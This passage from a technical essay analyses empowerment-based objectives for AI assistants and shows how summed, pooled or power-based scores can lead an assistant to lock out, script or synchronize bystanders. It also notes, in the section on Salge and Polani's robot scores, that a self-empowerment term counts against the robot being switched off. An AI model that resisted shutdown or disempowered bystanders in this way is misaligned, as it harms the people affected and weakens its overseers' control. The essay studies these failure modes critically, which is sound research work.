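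Inaltekin and Hanly simulated phones at random distances from a base station, and the best total usually came from having either one phone on or all of them. As the number of phones grows, it becomes almost certain that at least one is strong enough to justify switching off the rest. So when people share an outcome, a larger population can make the total more favourable to a single person.

### People with their own outcomes

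Summing works better when people care about different things. In the study-room example, Alice scores 2.63 bits when Bob picks one of the eight rooms at random. Bob scores 3 bits for control over which room he ends up in. Locking him out would raise her score by 0.54 bits but lower his from 3 to 0, so an assistant that maximizes the total doesn't lock him out.

The assistant might still script Bob's choices. Persuading him to always take room 1 raises Alice's score to 3 bits and leaves his capacity at 3 bits, since he could still enter any room. The total rises from 5.63 to 6 bits. If Bob were scored by effective empowerment instead, his score would drop to 0 and the total would fall to 3 bits, so the assistant would have no reason to script his choices.

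To find where the pressure disappears, suppose Alice and Bob have heaters in neighbouring flats. Each cares only about their own temperature, but a fraction c of the power of each person's adjustments leaks through the wall. When both are active, each scores

½ log₂(1 + 15/(1 + 15c)).

The two people's scores add up to more than the 2 bits of one person alone when c is below 4/15 (about 0.27). For any power P with a noise variance of 1, the threshold is √(1 + P)/P. This threshold falls as P rises, so more powerful actions require better insulation.

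At the threshold, each person has 1 bit when both are active. Just below it, the assistant leaves both alone. Just above it, the total is highest when one person has 2 bits and the other has none, so Bob loses all his control even though the total barely changes.

Bhaskaran, Hanly and colleagues (2010), in *Maximizing the Sum Rate in Symmetric Networks of Interfering Links*, prove that this abrupt switch occurs for any number of equally strong senders that interfere with each other equally. If each sender has to keep to one power level, the best total has either everyone at full power or only one sender active. Inaltekin and Hanly restate the threshold for n senders:

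c = [(1 + P) − (1 + P)^(1/n)] / [(n − 1) P ((1 + P)^(1/n) − 1)].

With a power of 15, the threshold rises from 0.27 for two people to 0.31 for four, and it approaches 1/ln 16, or 0.36, as the number of people grows. At a leakage of 0.3, the assistant would silence one of two neighbours but would leave all four active in a group of four. Their scores would total 2.05 bits, or about half a bit each.

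Alice and Bob could also take turns. If each used their heater half the time, at a power of 15, each would average 1 bit. The total would be 2 bits, the same as if the assistant silenced Bob permanently, so the fairer plan would score no higher. If the limit applies to average power instead, each person can use a power of 30 on their own turns, and the total rises to 2.48 bits. Being active together then gives a higher total than taking turns only if the leakage is below about 0.15.

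Bhaskaran and colleagues, who separated senders by frequency instead of time, found that with an average limit, the best plan is full sharing, separation or a mixture of the two. An assistant can find such a plan only if it can schedule access and its horizon covers everyone's turns.

### When treating others as noise loses nothing

All these totals treat other people's actions as noise, but people might do better by using the structure in each other's signals. The benchmark in network information theory is the sum capacity, the largest total rate at which every sender can reliably reach their own receiver by any method. If people can achieve the sum capacity while treating each other's signals as noise, the noise assumption doesn't understate the total.

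Shang, Kramer and Chen (2007), in *A New Outer Bound and the Noisy-Interference Sum-Rate Capacity*, proved that this holds for two people when interference is weak enough. For equal powers and equal leakage, their condition is

2√c (1 + cP) ≤ 1.

With a power of 15, c can be at most about 0.064. *Sum Capacity of the Gaussian Interference Channel in the Low Interference Regime* (Annapureddy and Veeravalli, 2008) also proved that treating interference as noise is optimal below a threshold. *Gaussian Interference Networks* (2008) explains that the receiver cannot exploit the structure of such weak interference. For larger symmetric networks, it gives a threshold on total interference that is the same for any number of users, so each user must interfere less as the number of users grows.

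This condition is much stricter than 4/15. A value below 4/15 (about 0.27) ensures that leaving both people active gives a higher score than silencing one, whereas a value below 0.064 ensures that no other method could give the pair a higher total rate.

With strong interference, the two questions can lead to opposite conclusions. If Alice's and Bob's adjustments each reach the other's outcome at full strength (c = 1), their scores total 0.95 bits when each person's actions are treated as noise for the other. The sum capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 15 + 15), or 2.48 bits, because each receiver can decode both people's messages. One person alone gets 2 bits, so silencing Bob appears to help only because his actions are treated as noise.

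But the higher figure may not describe anyone's control in daily life. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, a capacity describes coding over many repeated uses. Two neighbours who adjust their heaters to stay warm have not agreed on a code, so each may well experience the other's choices as noise.

A looser rule for many users requires each user's signal, in decibels, to be at least as strong as the strongest interference the user causes plus the strongest the user suffers. According to *On the Optimality of Treating Interference as Noise* (Geng, Sun and Jafar, 2014), treating interference as noise then comes within a constant gap of everything achievable. For equal neighbours, the rule means c²P is at most 1, so with a power of 15 the leakage can be up to 0.26. That is close to 4/15, and the two thresholds converge as power grows. The rule is of little use for scores of 1 or 2 bits, however,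 because a constant gap can be a large part of them.

The results so far concern actions of continuously varying strength. *Local Stability of Treating Interference as Noise* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for any number of people with finitely many actions and outcomes. The maximum sum of effective empowerments, taken over all independent ways of acting, equals the sum capacity whenever the channels are close enough to a world without interference. In that world, every outcome must be possible under every action, and different habits must produce different distributions of outcomes. Slightly unreliable switches for separate lamps meet these conditions, so the equality would still hold with a little crosstalk in the wiring. A single lamp shared by everyone is too far from such a world for the theorem to apply.

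### An assistant trained on the sum

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant in Disempower-Grid to maximize the user's discounted empowerment plus the bystander's, with equal weights. They tested it on 110 layouts, in which a person had to pick up a key before entering a goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander.

In those 106 layouts, the summed objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The summed objective also significantly raised the bystander's reward and significantly lowered the user's, compared with the assistant that served only the user. In one layout that Yang and colleagues plot in detail, the user lost both empowerment and reward, though both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

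How much this protects the bystander depends on the baseline for the 48%. Yang and colleagues give the baseline for the changes in reward but not for the changes in the bystander's empowerment. If they compared the summed objective with the user-only assistant, the bystander was still disempowered in nearly half the layouts. If they compared the end of training with its beginning, the new assistant had stopped harming the bystander in those layouts. The counts also match the November version's 110 variations of a single layout, which limits how far the result generalizes.

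The estimator favoured summing because it gave the two people separate outcomes and because its random moves prevented the assistant from raising the total just by changing someone's habits. The result is evidence that a sum can discourage an assistant from blocking people, but it does not show whether a sum based on predicted behaviour would lead an assistant to dictate what they do.

### Weights, numbers and whose loss counts

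Yang and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for how much weight each person should have. At the shared heater, no choice of weight leads the assistant to leave both people active. Suppose it maximizes Alice's score plus λ times Bob's, and can either silence one of them or leave both active. Leaving both active gives 0.48(1 + λ), while silencing Bob gives 2 and silencing Alice gives 2λ. The larger of 2 and 2λ is always greater than 0.48(1 + λ), so the assistant silences Bob if λ is below 1 and Alice if λ is above 1.

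Weighting the scores can protect Bob if the outcomes are separate enough. If a tenth of each neighbour's power leaks through the wall, each scores 1.40 bits when both are active. The assistant then leaves Bob alone if his weight is at least 0.42 times Alice's. Below that, her gain of 0.6 bits counts for more than his loss of 1.40 bits.

A guaranteed minimum is another option, but the assistant may give Bob no more than the minimum. *Power Control for Sum Rate Maximization on Interference Channels* (2014) describes earlier work on two wireless links that each have a minimum rate. The total is highest when either both links are at full power, or one is at full power and the other has just enough power to meet its minimum. If each person at the shared heater must have at least 0.25 bits, the highest total is 1.03 bits, with 0.78 for one person and exactly 0.25 for the other. With both at full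 power, each would have 0.48.

Adding people to the sum also reduces the user's share of it. With equal weights and nine bystanders, the user is only one of ten people counted, so the assistant may spend most of its effort on others. A small benefit to many people can also outweigh a large loss to one. If locking a door reduces Bob's empowerment by 1 bit and increases that of a hundred others by 0.02 bits each, the total rises by 1 bit. Dividing the bystanders' total by their number keeps the user's share constant, but each bystander's loss then counts for less as the number of bystanders grows.

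Yang and colleagues add that the assistant may not know what actions each bystander can take. The way the scorer describes each person can also act as a hidden weight on that person's score. If the program records Alice's position to the nearest cell but Bob's only to the nearest room, Alice can score more bits than Bob for the same freedom of movement. Adding scores makes sense only if they are based on comparable action lists, outcomes and horizons.

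Even then, a bit may not be worth the same to everyone. Going from one reachable outcome to two adds 1 bit, as does going from 512 to 1,024. A plain sum counts these gains equally, while an inequality-averse total would give more weight to the person with fewer options. Someone also has to decide who belongs in the sum, since the assistant has no reason to protect anyone left out. Yang and colleagues suggest that accepting a lower reward for the user may fit broader social values better, but they leave open whose interests an assistant should serve.

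### Two meanings of "joint empowerment"

Yang and colleagues call their sum "joint empowerment" and credit the idea to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. But the earlier paper uses the name for pooled empowerment, the capacity of one channel from everybody's actions together to the next state:

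max over joint ways of acting of I(S′; A₁, …, Aₙ | s),

where s is the current state and S′ the next one. The two quantities can differ even for the lamp. The pooled score is 1 bit whatever Alice's and Bob's habits are, while the sum of their predicted-behaviour capacities ranges from 0 to 2.

Van der Heiden and colleagues added the pooled score to a reward that all their agents shared, to improve coordination. Their results are not evidence that a sum protects bystanders, and the 110-layout experiment does not test the pooled score. "Joint empowerment" can mean either score, and readers can tell which one a system maximizes by checking whether the formula adds several mutual informations or contains only one.

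## Scoring the group as one channel or rewarding influence between people

Adding up individual scores still counts each person's choices as noise in everybody else's channel. Pooled empowerment removes that noise by treating all the actions together as one message. For Alice and Bob, it is

C_pool = max over p(a, b) of I(A, B; S).

The noise term is now H(S | A, B), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once both actions are known. Bob's choice is part of the message, so it no longer obscures Alice's. At the staircase lamp, the two actions together determine the outcome, so the pooled score is always 1 bit.

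An assistant can't raise this score just by taking options away from someone in the pool, because the maximum already covers every way of acting that leaves those options unused. Making someone predictable doesn't raise it either, since the maximum ignores actual habits. In the study-room example, suppose the outcome is where both people end up. Bob can enter any of eight rooms, and for each of these Alice can end up in one of the other seven or in the hall, so there are 64 outcomes and the pooled score is 6 bits. Locking Bob out would cut it to 3.17 bits. Persuading him to keep to room 1 would leave it at 6 bits, even though the same persuasion raised the sum of predicted-behaviour scores.

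### Who holds the control

This protection disappears when people share an outcome. If someone locks Bob's switch, Alice can still turn the lamp on or off, and the pooled score is still 1 bit. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, gives a formula that shows what the single number leaves out. Let C be a signal that both people can see before they act, such as a timetable or an instruction, and suppose that nothing else links their choices. Then

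I(A, B; S) = I(A; S | C) + I(B; S | C) + I(C; S) + I(A; B | C, S).

The first two terms are what Alice and Bob each contribute alone. The third is the signal's influence on the outcome, and the last is the influence the two people have only in combination. The table applies the formula to four ways of running the lamp, with values in bits.

| How the lamp is run | Alice alone | Bob alone | Signal | Only in combination |
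|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flip at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice flips at random, Bob's switch is locked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A timetable tells them whose turn it is to choose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice obeys a random signal, Bob never flips | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1 bit. Locking Bob out doesn't change the pooled score, so an assistant that maximizes that score could lock him out for a trivial advantage, such as saving electricity. In the last row, neither person chooses anything, and whoever sends the signal controls the lamp.

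The result also depends on who is in the pool. If Carol has a third switch and flips it at random, a pool of only Alice and Bob scores 0 bits, and locking Carol's switch raises the score to 1 bit. Pooling therefore keeps members' choices from counting as noise, but the score can still reward restricting people outside the pool. If the pool includes the assistant and the assistant has its own switch, the score stays at 1 bit even after both people have lost theirs.

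### The bonus for acting in lockstep

At the shared heater, Alice scores 2 bits when she acts alone. If Alice and Bob adjust their dials independently, each with a power of 15, their total power is 30 and the pooled information is ½ log₂ 31 = 2.48 bits. The pooled score is therefore higher when both are active, whereas the sum of their separate scores was higher when Bob was silenced.

But the pooled information is higher still if the two dials always move together. The temperature change then doubles, which quadruples the power to 60 and gives ½ log₂ 61 = 2.97 bits. With ten people, the pooled information is 3.62 bits if they adjust their dials independently and 5.28 bits if they move them in lockstep. In lockstep, one number determines all the adjustments. Alice might choose it while Bob copies her, or both might follow an instruction from the assistant. The pooled score is the same either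 way, because it is calculated as if a single agent controlled all the dials.

If the score measures pooled information from people's actual behaviour, the assistant has a reason to synchronize them, because bringing Alice and Bob into lockstep raises the score by 0.49 bits. If the score uses capacity, the assistant has no reason to change their habits, because the maximum already assumes lockstep and the score is 2.97 bits however they behave. However, that score includes control that they have only if they act in lockstep.

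Capdepuy and colleagues studied this difference in 2012 using the multiple-access channel. Its total capacity is the largest pooled information when people act independently. Its joint capacity, which is the pooled empowerment defined above, also allows them to coordinate. They prove that coordination through a shared signal adds nothing if the scorer leaves out the signal's own information. For each value of the signal, the two people act independently, so the information they add to the signal's own cannot exceed the total capacity. A scorer can therefore remove the lockstep bonus by using total capacity, which gives 2.48 bits for the heater. But the lamp would still score 1 bit with Bob locked out.

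### How large the bonus can be

Whether coordination raises the pooled score depends on the world. If Alice and Bob have separate lamps, their pooled score is 2 bits, and copying each other would only reduce the information they convey to 1 bit. If they have two switches for one lamp, coordination lets them take turns but doesn't raise the score. Coordination does raise it when an outcome requires agreement. Capdepuy and colleagues examine a channel in which the outcome matches the two agents' choice if they agree and is a coin toss if they don't. Agents who choose independently can convey half a bit through this channel, while agents who always make the same choice can convey a whole bit.

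In the two-agent corridor, the bonus from coordinating is small. If the agents start side by side and can also stand still, their nine pairs of moves lead to only six arrangements, because four of the pairs leave both agents where they were. Agents that coordinate can make all six arrangements equally likely, which raises the pooled information from 2.5 to 2.58 bits. With one empty tile between the agents, coordinating raises it from 2.92 to 3 bits, and with two empty tiles there is no bonus.

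Capdepuy and colleagues sampled channels with two actions per agent and four outcomes to find out how large the bonus can get. Joint capacity was never more than twice total capacity, and searches with other numbers of actions found no exception. In his thesis, Capdepuy conjectures that doubling is the limit for two actions per agent, and he hopes for a proof covering two or more agents.

Doubling is not the limit when people have many actions. Suppose a machine has two dials, each numbered from 1 to 15. If Alice and Bob choose the same number, the machine makes the product with that number, and otherwise it makes nothing. By coordinating, they can bring about any of 16 outcomes, so the joint capacity is 4 bits. If they choose independently, with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ for number i, they match with probability s = Σ pᵢqᵢ, and the entropy of the outcome is

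(1 − s) log₂(1/(1 − s)) + Σ pᵢqᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) + Σ pᵢqᵢ log₂(1/qᵢ).

Since x log₂(1/x) never exceeds 0.531, each of the three terms is at most 0.531 bits. The total capacity is therefore below 1.6 bits, however many numbers the dials have.

An assistant that maximizes pooled capacity would choose this machine over two separate three-way switches, which score 3.17 bits together. But the machine does almost nothing for people who haven't agreed on a number, while the switches let each person choose among three outcomes without consulting anyone. The pooled score can therefore be higher for arrangements in which nobody can achieve much alone.

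### When self-interested agents cooperate

Capdepuy and colleagues expect agents that maximize their own empowerment to coordinate spontaneously, because an agent has more control when it knows something about what the others will do. Capdepuy's thesis tests such agents in worlds where current actions determine later control, with mixed results.

In a competitive test, the world has two states. Agent A's action largely decides what happens next in one state, and agent B's in the other. Capdepuy found one Nash equilibrium, in which each agent has about 0.06 bits, although other ways of behaving would give each of them about 0.15 bits.

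The table of probabilities shows why. When A is in control, B always takes the action that gives B the better chance of taking over. That action also makes A's control less reliable, so A gets the state it aims for 70% of the time instead of 80%, and A's capacity while in control falls from 0.28 bits to 0.12. A does the same to B when B is in control. Both agents behave completely predictably, so the loss doesn't come from random behaviour.

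In a collaborative test, both agents have high scores in the same state. The best equilibrium gives each agent 0.50 bits, the most that either could have. Three other equilibria have scores of 0.16, 0.23 and 0.44 bits, and the analysis doesn't guarantee that agents will reach the best one. In the best equilibrium, their actions share 0.72 bits of information, but Capdepuy points out that this is specific to the example. A slightly different channel could give the same control with no correlation, so a scorer can't measure cooperation by checking whether people's actions match.

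His third test put two climbers on a mountain with six levels. A climber at the top can descend to any level, so the top offers the most control. An attempt to climb succeeds one time in ten without help and seven times in ten with help from a partner one level up. When a search program adjusted each climber's behaviour in turn to raise that climber's own score, it cycled between poor solutions, such as 0.66 and 1.10 bits per climber. When it adjusted both climbers' behaviour to raise their combined score, it usually found a solution with 1.55 bits each, in which they coordinated closely. Capdepuy suggests that the climbers scored individually may have failed because their scores covered only one step ahead, which was too short to show the benefit of helping.

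Capdepuy found a similar gap in a crowd of a thousand agents on a grid. Agents that moved at random had 0.40 bits of empowerment on average, and agents that each pursued their own score had 0.53 to 0.60. When he searched for a single behavioural rule that would give all of them high empowerment, the best result was 1.38 bits. Selfish agents crowded together and restricted each other's movement.

These experiments show that concern for other agents' scores can leave everyone with more control. They do not support pooling in particular, because the climbers' combined score was a sum of separate scores. Capdepuy also describes a less friendly way to coordinate, in which an agent that learned to model the others "would try to control the other agents" to secure its own control.

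### Pooled empowerment as a training bonus

Van der Heiden and colleagues used pooled empowerment in 2020 to solve a practical problem. Agents that learn a task together can come to rely on their partners' habits, and then fail when a partner does something else. The researchers therefore gave agents a bonus for reaching states with a high social score:

reward = r(s, a) + E(s′).

Here r is the reward for the shared task, and E is either pooled empowerment or transfer empowerment. Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another's. The paper describes pooled empowerment as the empowerment of the group "if seen as a single organism". The pooled version also takes less computation, since the computation needed to score every pair grows with the square of the number of agents.

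In one task, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding or being told who should go where. The main baseline was MADDPG, a standard method in which each agent learns from all agents' observations during training but later acts on its own. It succeeded in 80.5% of episodes and had a collision rate of 53.3%. Adding the pooled bonus raised success to 95.9% and cut the collision rate to 13.3%. Adding the transfer bonus instead raised success to 89.9% and cut the collision rate to 43.3%. A rival bonus called social influence, which rewards the information that agents' actual actions share, did worse than MADDPG alone, with a success rate of 61.9% and a collision rate of 70.3%.

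Van der Heiden and colleagues also tested the pooled bonus with three simulated cars. It reduced the collision rate from 12.7% to 5.6% at junctions and from 31.9% to 12.4% on roads with obstacles. The cars reacted to each other sooner and left room for others to merge.

These tasks suit pooling because each agent has its own position. As with the study rooms, an agent that restricts another's movement removes outcomes from the pool, so the bonus is higher when every agent can move. None of the tasks has a single outcome that one agent could take over from the others without lowering the score.

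The task reward also accounts for much of the agents' success, since it rewarded them for covering all the landmarks or staying on the road and directly penalized collisions. Van der Heiden and colleagues trained no agents on the social score alone, so their results don't show that the score would be safe without a task reward to correct it. A fairer test for an assistant would remove the task reward and include a bystander whose interests conflict with the group's.

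### Rewarding one agent for responding to another

Transfer empowerment from agent k to agent j is

E(k → j) = max over ω of I(Aᵏₜ; Aʲₜ₊₁ | sₜ),

where ω is a hypothetical way for k to choose its actions. The score is high if j's next action would depend reliably on what k did. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, tested this bonus in three tasks with a speaker and a listener. The speaker knew which landmark was the target but could only send symbols, and the listener had to move there. The simple task had a symbol for each landmark. The challenging task had fewer symbols than landmarks, so the speaker did better to give directions. The hard task added obstacles and hid the landmarks from the listener.

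The table gives the listener's average distance from the target after training and, for the hard task, the rate at which it hit obstacles. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Simple | Challenging | Hard | Obstacle hits, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| With social influence | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| With transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

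The transfer bonus nearly doubled the listener's distance from its target in the simple task, made little difference in the challenging one, and helped in the hard one. The 2020 paper had reported a slight improvement on a similar simple task, so this result weakens the evidence that the bonus does no harm. Obstacle hits are an incomplete measure of success, since social influence produced the fewest hits but left the listener furthest from its target.

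To see what the listeners had learned, van der Heiden and colleagues sent them each symbol repeatedly and plotted where they went. With the transfer bonus, the speaker had "nearly perfect control" over the listener's actions. One symbol made the listener wait, which the baseline listener never did. Such control is a success in this task because the listener cannot see where to go and both agents want the same thing.

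Between people, the same result can amount to scripting. For any one way of acting, the information that Alice's actions share with Bob's is

I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A).

If Bob has eight possible actions, the score reaches its maximum of 3 bits only when Alice's action fully determines his, as the diner's order determines what the obedient waiter brings. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure whether a reaction is good, and leave that to the task reward. Without such a reward, an assistant that maximized transfer from Alice to Bob would gain as much from a threat as from a clear request that Bob is glad to follow.

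A person can respond to someone else and still have choices of their own. Suppose the waiter also picks one of eight glasses for the diner's water, so his full action is one of 64 combinations of dish and glass. He can bring the dish the diner ordered, which gives the diner 3 bits of influence, and still choose the glass freely. The transfer score would be the same if the diner's order also fixed the glass, so a scorer who wants to detect scripting has to measure H(B | A) separately.

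High transfer in both directions also doesn't guarantee that anyone is choosing. Suppose Alice and Bob each have two actions and always repeat what the other did last. Each person's next action would change if the other's last action had been different, so both transfer scores are 1 bit, even though they only copy each other after the first step.

Transfer empowerment differs from social influence because it maximizes over ω. Social influence requires agents to keep varying their actual behaviour, which can interfere with a good plan once they have found one. Transfer empowerment measures what would happen if the leader acted differently, so a diner who orders soup every day still scores 3 bits. The leader can settle into a habit, but the follower must stay ready to respond to orders the leader may never give.

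### Combining an assistant's score with a person's

Other researchers have combined transfer empowerment with individual scores to guide a helper that has no task reward. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed the dungeon-game companion that Salge and Polani describe. It chooses the action with the highest expected value of

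0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × companion-to-player transfer + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment.

They found the weights by experimentation. In this formula, transfer runs from the companion's actions to what the player perceives, not to what the player does. Salge and Polani propose three similar scores for robots in their 2017 paper, but there transfer runs the other way, from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. The table lists the social pressures that follow from each term.

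| Term | What it encourages | Pressure on people |
|---|---|---|
| Helper's own empowerment | Staying able to act | Avoid, block or script anyone unpredictable, including the user |
| User's empowerment | Keeping the user able to act | Suppress or script bystanders |
| Helper-to-user transfer | Staying where it can affect the user | Intrude on the user or direct their attention |
| User-to-helper transfer | Staying within reach and reacting reliably | Keep other people from interfering with the user's commands |

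The companion's own empowerment was lowest in corners and corridors, so with that term alone it would have stayed in the middle of a room when the player left. A transfer weight of at least 0.3 made it follow. The term for the player's empowerment led it to settle diagonally beside the player, where it blocked none of the player's moves.

When enemies threatened both the player and the companion, the weights determined whose safety came first. The companion saved itself before killing the player's attacker if the player could survive a hit, but sacrificed itself if the next hit would have killed the player.

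Guckelsberger and colleagues had to adjust the player's score to account for injury. In the game, wounded characters can do everything that healthy ones can, so an injury doesn't reduce empowerment until death comes within the horizon. The companion therefore ignored harm that wasn't about to be fatal. The researchers changed the companion's model so that a character's actions fail more often as their health declines, and it then protected the player from minor injuries too. Pain or injury can likewise leave a person's empowerment score unchanged if it doesn't reduce their options.

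The evidence for this design is a few scripted scenes that the researchers describe and show on video. They did not measure how well the companion helped human players, and the scenes include enemies but no bystanders.

The transfer term in the companion's formula keeps the companion close enough to help the player, but it can also keep an opponent close enough to do damage. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius reused it this way in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), where the opponent minimizes the player's empowerment while maximizing its own. An assistant rewarded for its influence over a user could likewise interrupt them with constant alerts, since the term counts any effect on what the user perceives.

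Salge and Polani reverse the direction, so the machine responds to the person. The robot can raise the score by reacting consistently to the person. This scripts the robot's behavior, and no person has to give up any choices. The other two terms work much as they do in the game. In one simulation, a laser barrier blocks a person's path but cannot harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximizes it would clear the way. When the robot is far away, its exact position doesn't affect the person's empowerment, so this term doesn't guide its movement.

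The robot's own empowerment is the hardest term to justify in a shared home. Salge and Polani include it so that the robot preserves itself, but it would also give the robot a reason to avoid unpredictable people, including those it serves. Being switched off reduces the robot's empowerment to zero, so the term also counts against letting anyone switch it off.

Neither formula protects a bystander such as Bob. A robot that reliably obeys Alice gives her a new way to affect him, and none of the three scores includes his loss of empowerment. His unpredictable actions also still add noise to her channels to the world and to the robot. Adding his empowerment as a fourth term would give the robot a reason to avoid harming him, but someone would have to decide how much weight it gets relative to Alice's.

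## Counting attainable goals and favouring the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use axioms to derive how much Bob's loss should count against Alice's gain. They also base their score on the goals a person could attain instead of the information in the person's actions, and call this score power. An earlier version appeared in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025).

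### From goals to a total

A goal is a set of states that a person might want, such as all states in which the lamp is lit. The robot doesn't try to learn which goal a person has. For every possible goal g, it computes how likely the person h would be to reach g if they were pursuing it. This is the person's capability:

C_h(s, g) is 1 if state s already satisfies g. Otherwise, it is γ_h times the expected value of C_h(s′, g), where s′ is the next state.

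If the world ends without satisfying g, the capability is 0. The discount γ_h lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a goal counts for less the longer it takes to reach.

The expected value depends on how everyone behaves, which the robot predicts using a model of what people do when they pursue each goal. The robot assumes that Alice pursues g, and it averages Bob's behaviour over all the goals he might have. In this predicted-behaviour model, Bob's actual goal is unknown, so his choices still lower Alice's power, as they lowered her capacity.

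Individual power combines the capabilities:

I_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_h(s, g)^ζ.

Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which favours reliability. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals that can each be attained with probability ½ give 4 × (½)² = 1 and so 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits, and someone who has no control over k equally likely outcomes has −log₂ k.

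The total over people at one moment is

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h(s)),

where ξ, which must be positive, sets the aversion to inequality. The arithmetic is easiest with the sum inside the logarithm of I_h, which works as an effective number of goals. With ξ = 1, the total is minus the logarithm of the sum of one over each person's number. Someone with few attainable goals contributes a large term to that sum, so helping them raises the total most.

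The long-term score adds up these totals over time and over uncertainty:

L(s_t) = −log₂ E[(Σ_{u≥t} γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−η P(s_u)))^ρ].

Here γ_r is the robot's discount, and the positive parameters η and ρ penalize uneven power over time and uncertainty about the future. The robot maximizes L "softly", choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always picking the best one. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to strict maximization because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

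### Protecting a person's last choice

Three of the axioms govern trade-offs between people. The first is the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, under which shifting power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, as long as their order doesn't reverse. Under the second, some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. Under the third, adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged. Combined with more technical axioms, such as treating everyone alike, these lead to the formula for P. The formula still follows if either of the first two is dropped.

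The formula protects a person's last binary choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 cannot be made up by raising k others from 1 bit each to any level, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 1, this protects Bob against one other person's gain, but not against gains by two people. If Bob and two others have 1 bit each, taking away Bob's bit raises the total if the other two end up with more than 2 bits each. To guarantee Bob's last bit against a thousand others, ξ would have to be about 10.

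Away from this floor, the trade-offs are milder. The 2025 paper calculates them for ξ = 1 in a deterministic world. If Bob has many options, the robot can make up for taking one away by giving at least two options to someone who has as many as Bob, or at least five to someone who has twice as many.

Under the formula, every additional person with finite power lowers the total, so leaving Bob out always gives a higher total than including him. Heitzig and Potham expect very large settings to raise problems of population ethics and of deciding who counts as human.

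### The shared lamp, counted in goals

The guarantee covers people who have a bit of power to lose, but Bob does not in the staircase lamp example. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this case, so the following figures are new calculations using their formulas.

Each person has three possible goals: the lamp ending up lit, the lamp ending up off, and the starting state, before anyone has acted. The starting state is included because the paper requires every state to satisfy at least one goal. The calculation uses ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and a discount close to 1. It assumes that someone who wants light flips their switch, someone who wants darkness leaves it alone, and someone whose goal is already met tosses a coin to decide. Bob therefore flips his switch half the time, averaged over his goals.

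When both people are free to act, Alice has an even chance of getting the lamp into the state she wants. Her number of goals is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, and Bob's is the same. If the assistant locks Bob's switch, Alice's number rises to 3. Bob's stays at 1.5, because Alice might want the lamp on or off, so he still has an even chance of getting the state he wants. The table gives the scores in bits.

| Arrangement | Alice | Bob | Total |
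|---|---|---|---|
| Both free | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Bob locked out | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| One switch connected at random | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| A lamp each | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.58 |

An assistant that can only lock Bob's switch or leave it alone will lock it. Aversion to inequality doesn't protect Bob, because in this model he had no control to lose. The lock creates inequality by increasing Alice's power, but the formula doesn't penalise inequality in itself, so the total rises whenever one person gains and nobody loses.

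These parameters are within the paper's permitted ranges, except the discount of 1, which is only the limit of its range. With a discount of 0.99, the totals in the table become −0.42, −0.01, 0.07 and 0.57. No permitted choice of ζ, ξ or γ_h would keep Bob's switch unlocked, since locking it always raises Alice's power and leaves Bob's unchanged.

Under the formula, the assistant does help Bob if it has better options. Giving each person their own lamp scores highest by a wide margin. Even with a single lamp, the assistant could install a device that connects one person's switch at random. Each person would then get the lamp setting they want three times in four, and the total would be slightly higher than with Bob locked out. With ζ = 4, which puts more weight on reliability, locking Bob out scores slightly higher than the random device.

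Scripting has the same effect as the lock. If the assistant gets Bob to leave his switch alone no matter what he wants, Alice has 1.58 bits, Bob has 0.58 and the total is 0.

In a talk abstract, Heitzig (2025) writes that an agent that fully maximized the measure would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, relative to its world model and to this definition of power. Locking Bob's switch is consistent with that guarantee. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a weaker use of the measure, in which the robot serves its user but must not let the total fall over the long run. Locking the switch would meet that condition too, because it raises the total.

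### When Bob has something to lose

The result changes if the lock also takes away goals that Bob could attain. Suppose his switch is on a landing that leads to a balcony and a study, and the assistant can keep him from the switch only by closing the landing. Reaching each place is a separate goal that he is certain to attain if he tries, and he still flips the switch half the time on average. His number of goals is 3.5 while he is free and 1.5 once the landing is closed. The total is 0.07 with the landing open and 0 with it closed, so the assistant leaves it open. If the landing led only to the balcony, the total with it open would be −0.09, and the assistant would close it. Bob's protection depends on how many other goals the lock would take from him and on whether the scorer has listed them.

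The study rooms are a clearer example. Each person's possible goals are the eight rooms, the hall and the starting state. Bob enters a room unless the assistant locks him out, in which case he stays in the hall.

| Bob's situation | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the room he wants | 3.02 | 3.17 | 2.09 |
| Locked out | 3.32 | 1 | 0.74 |
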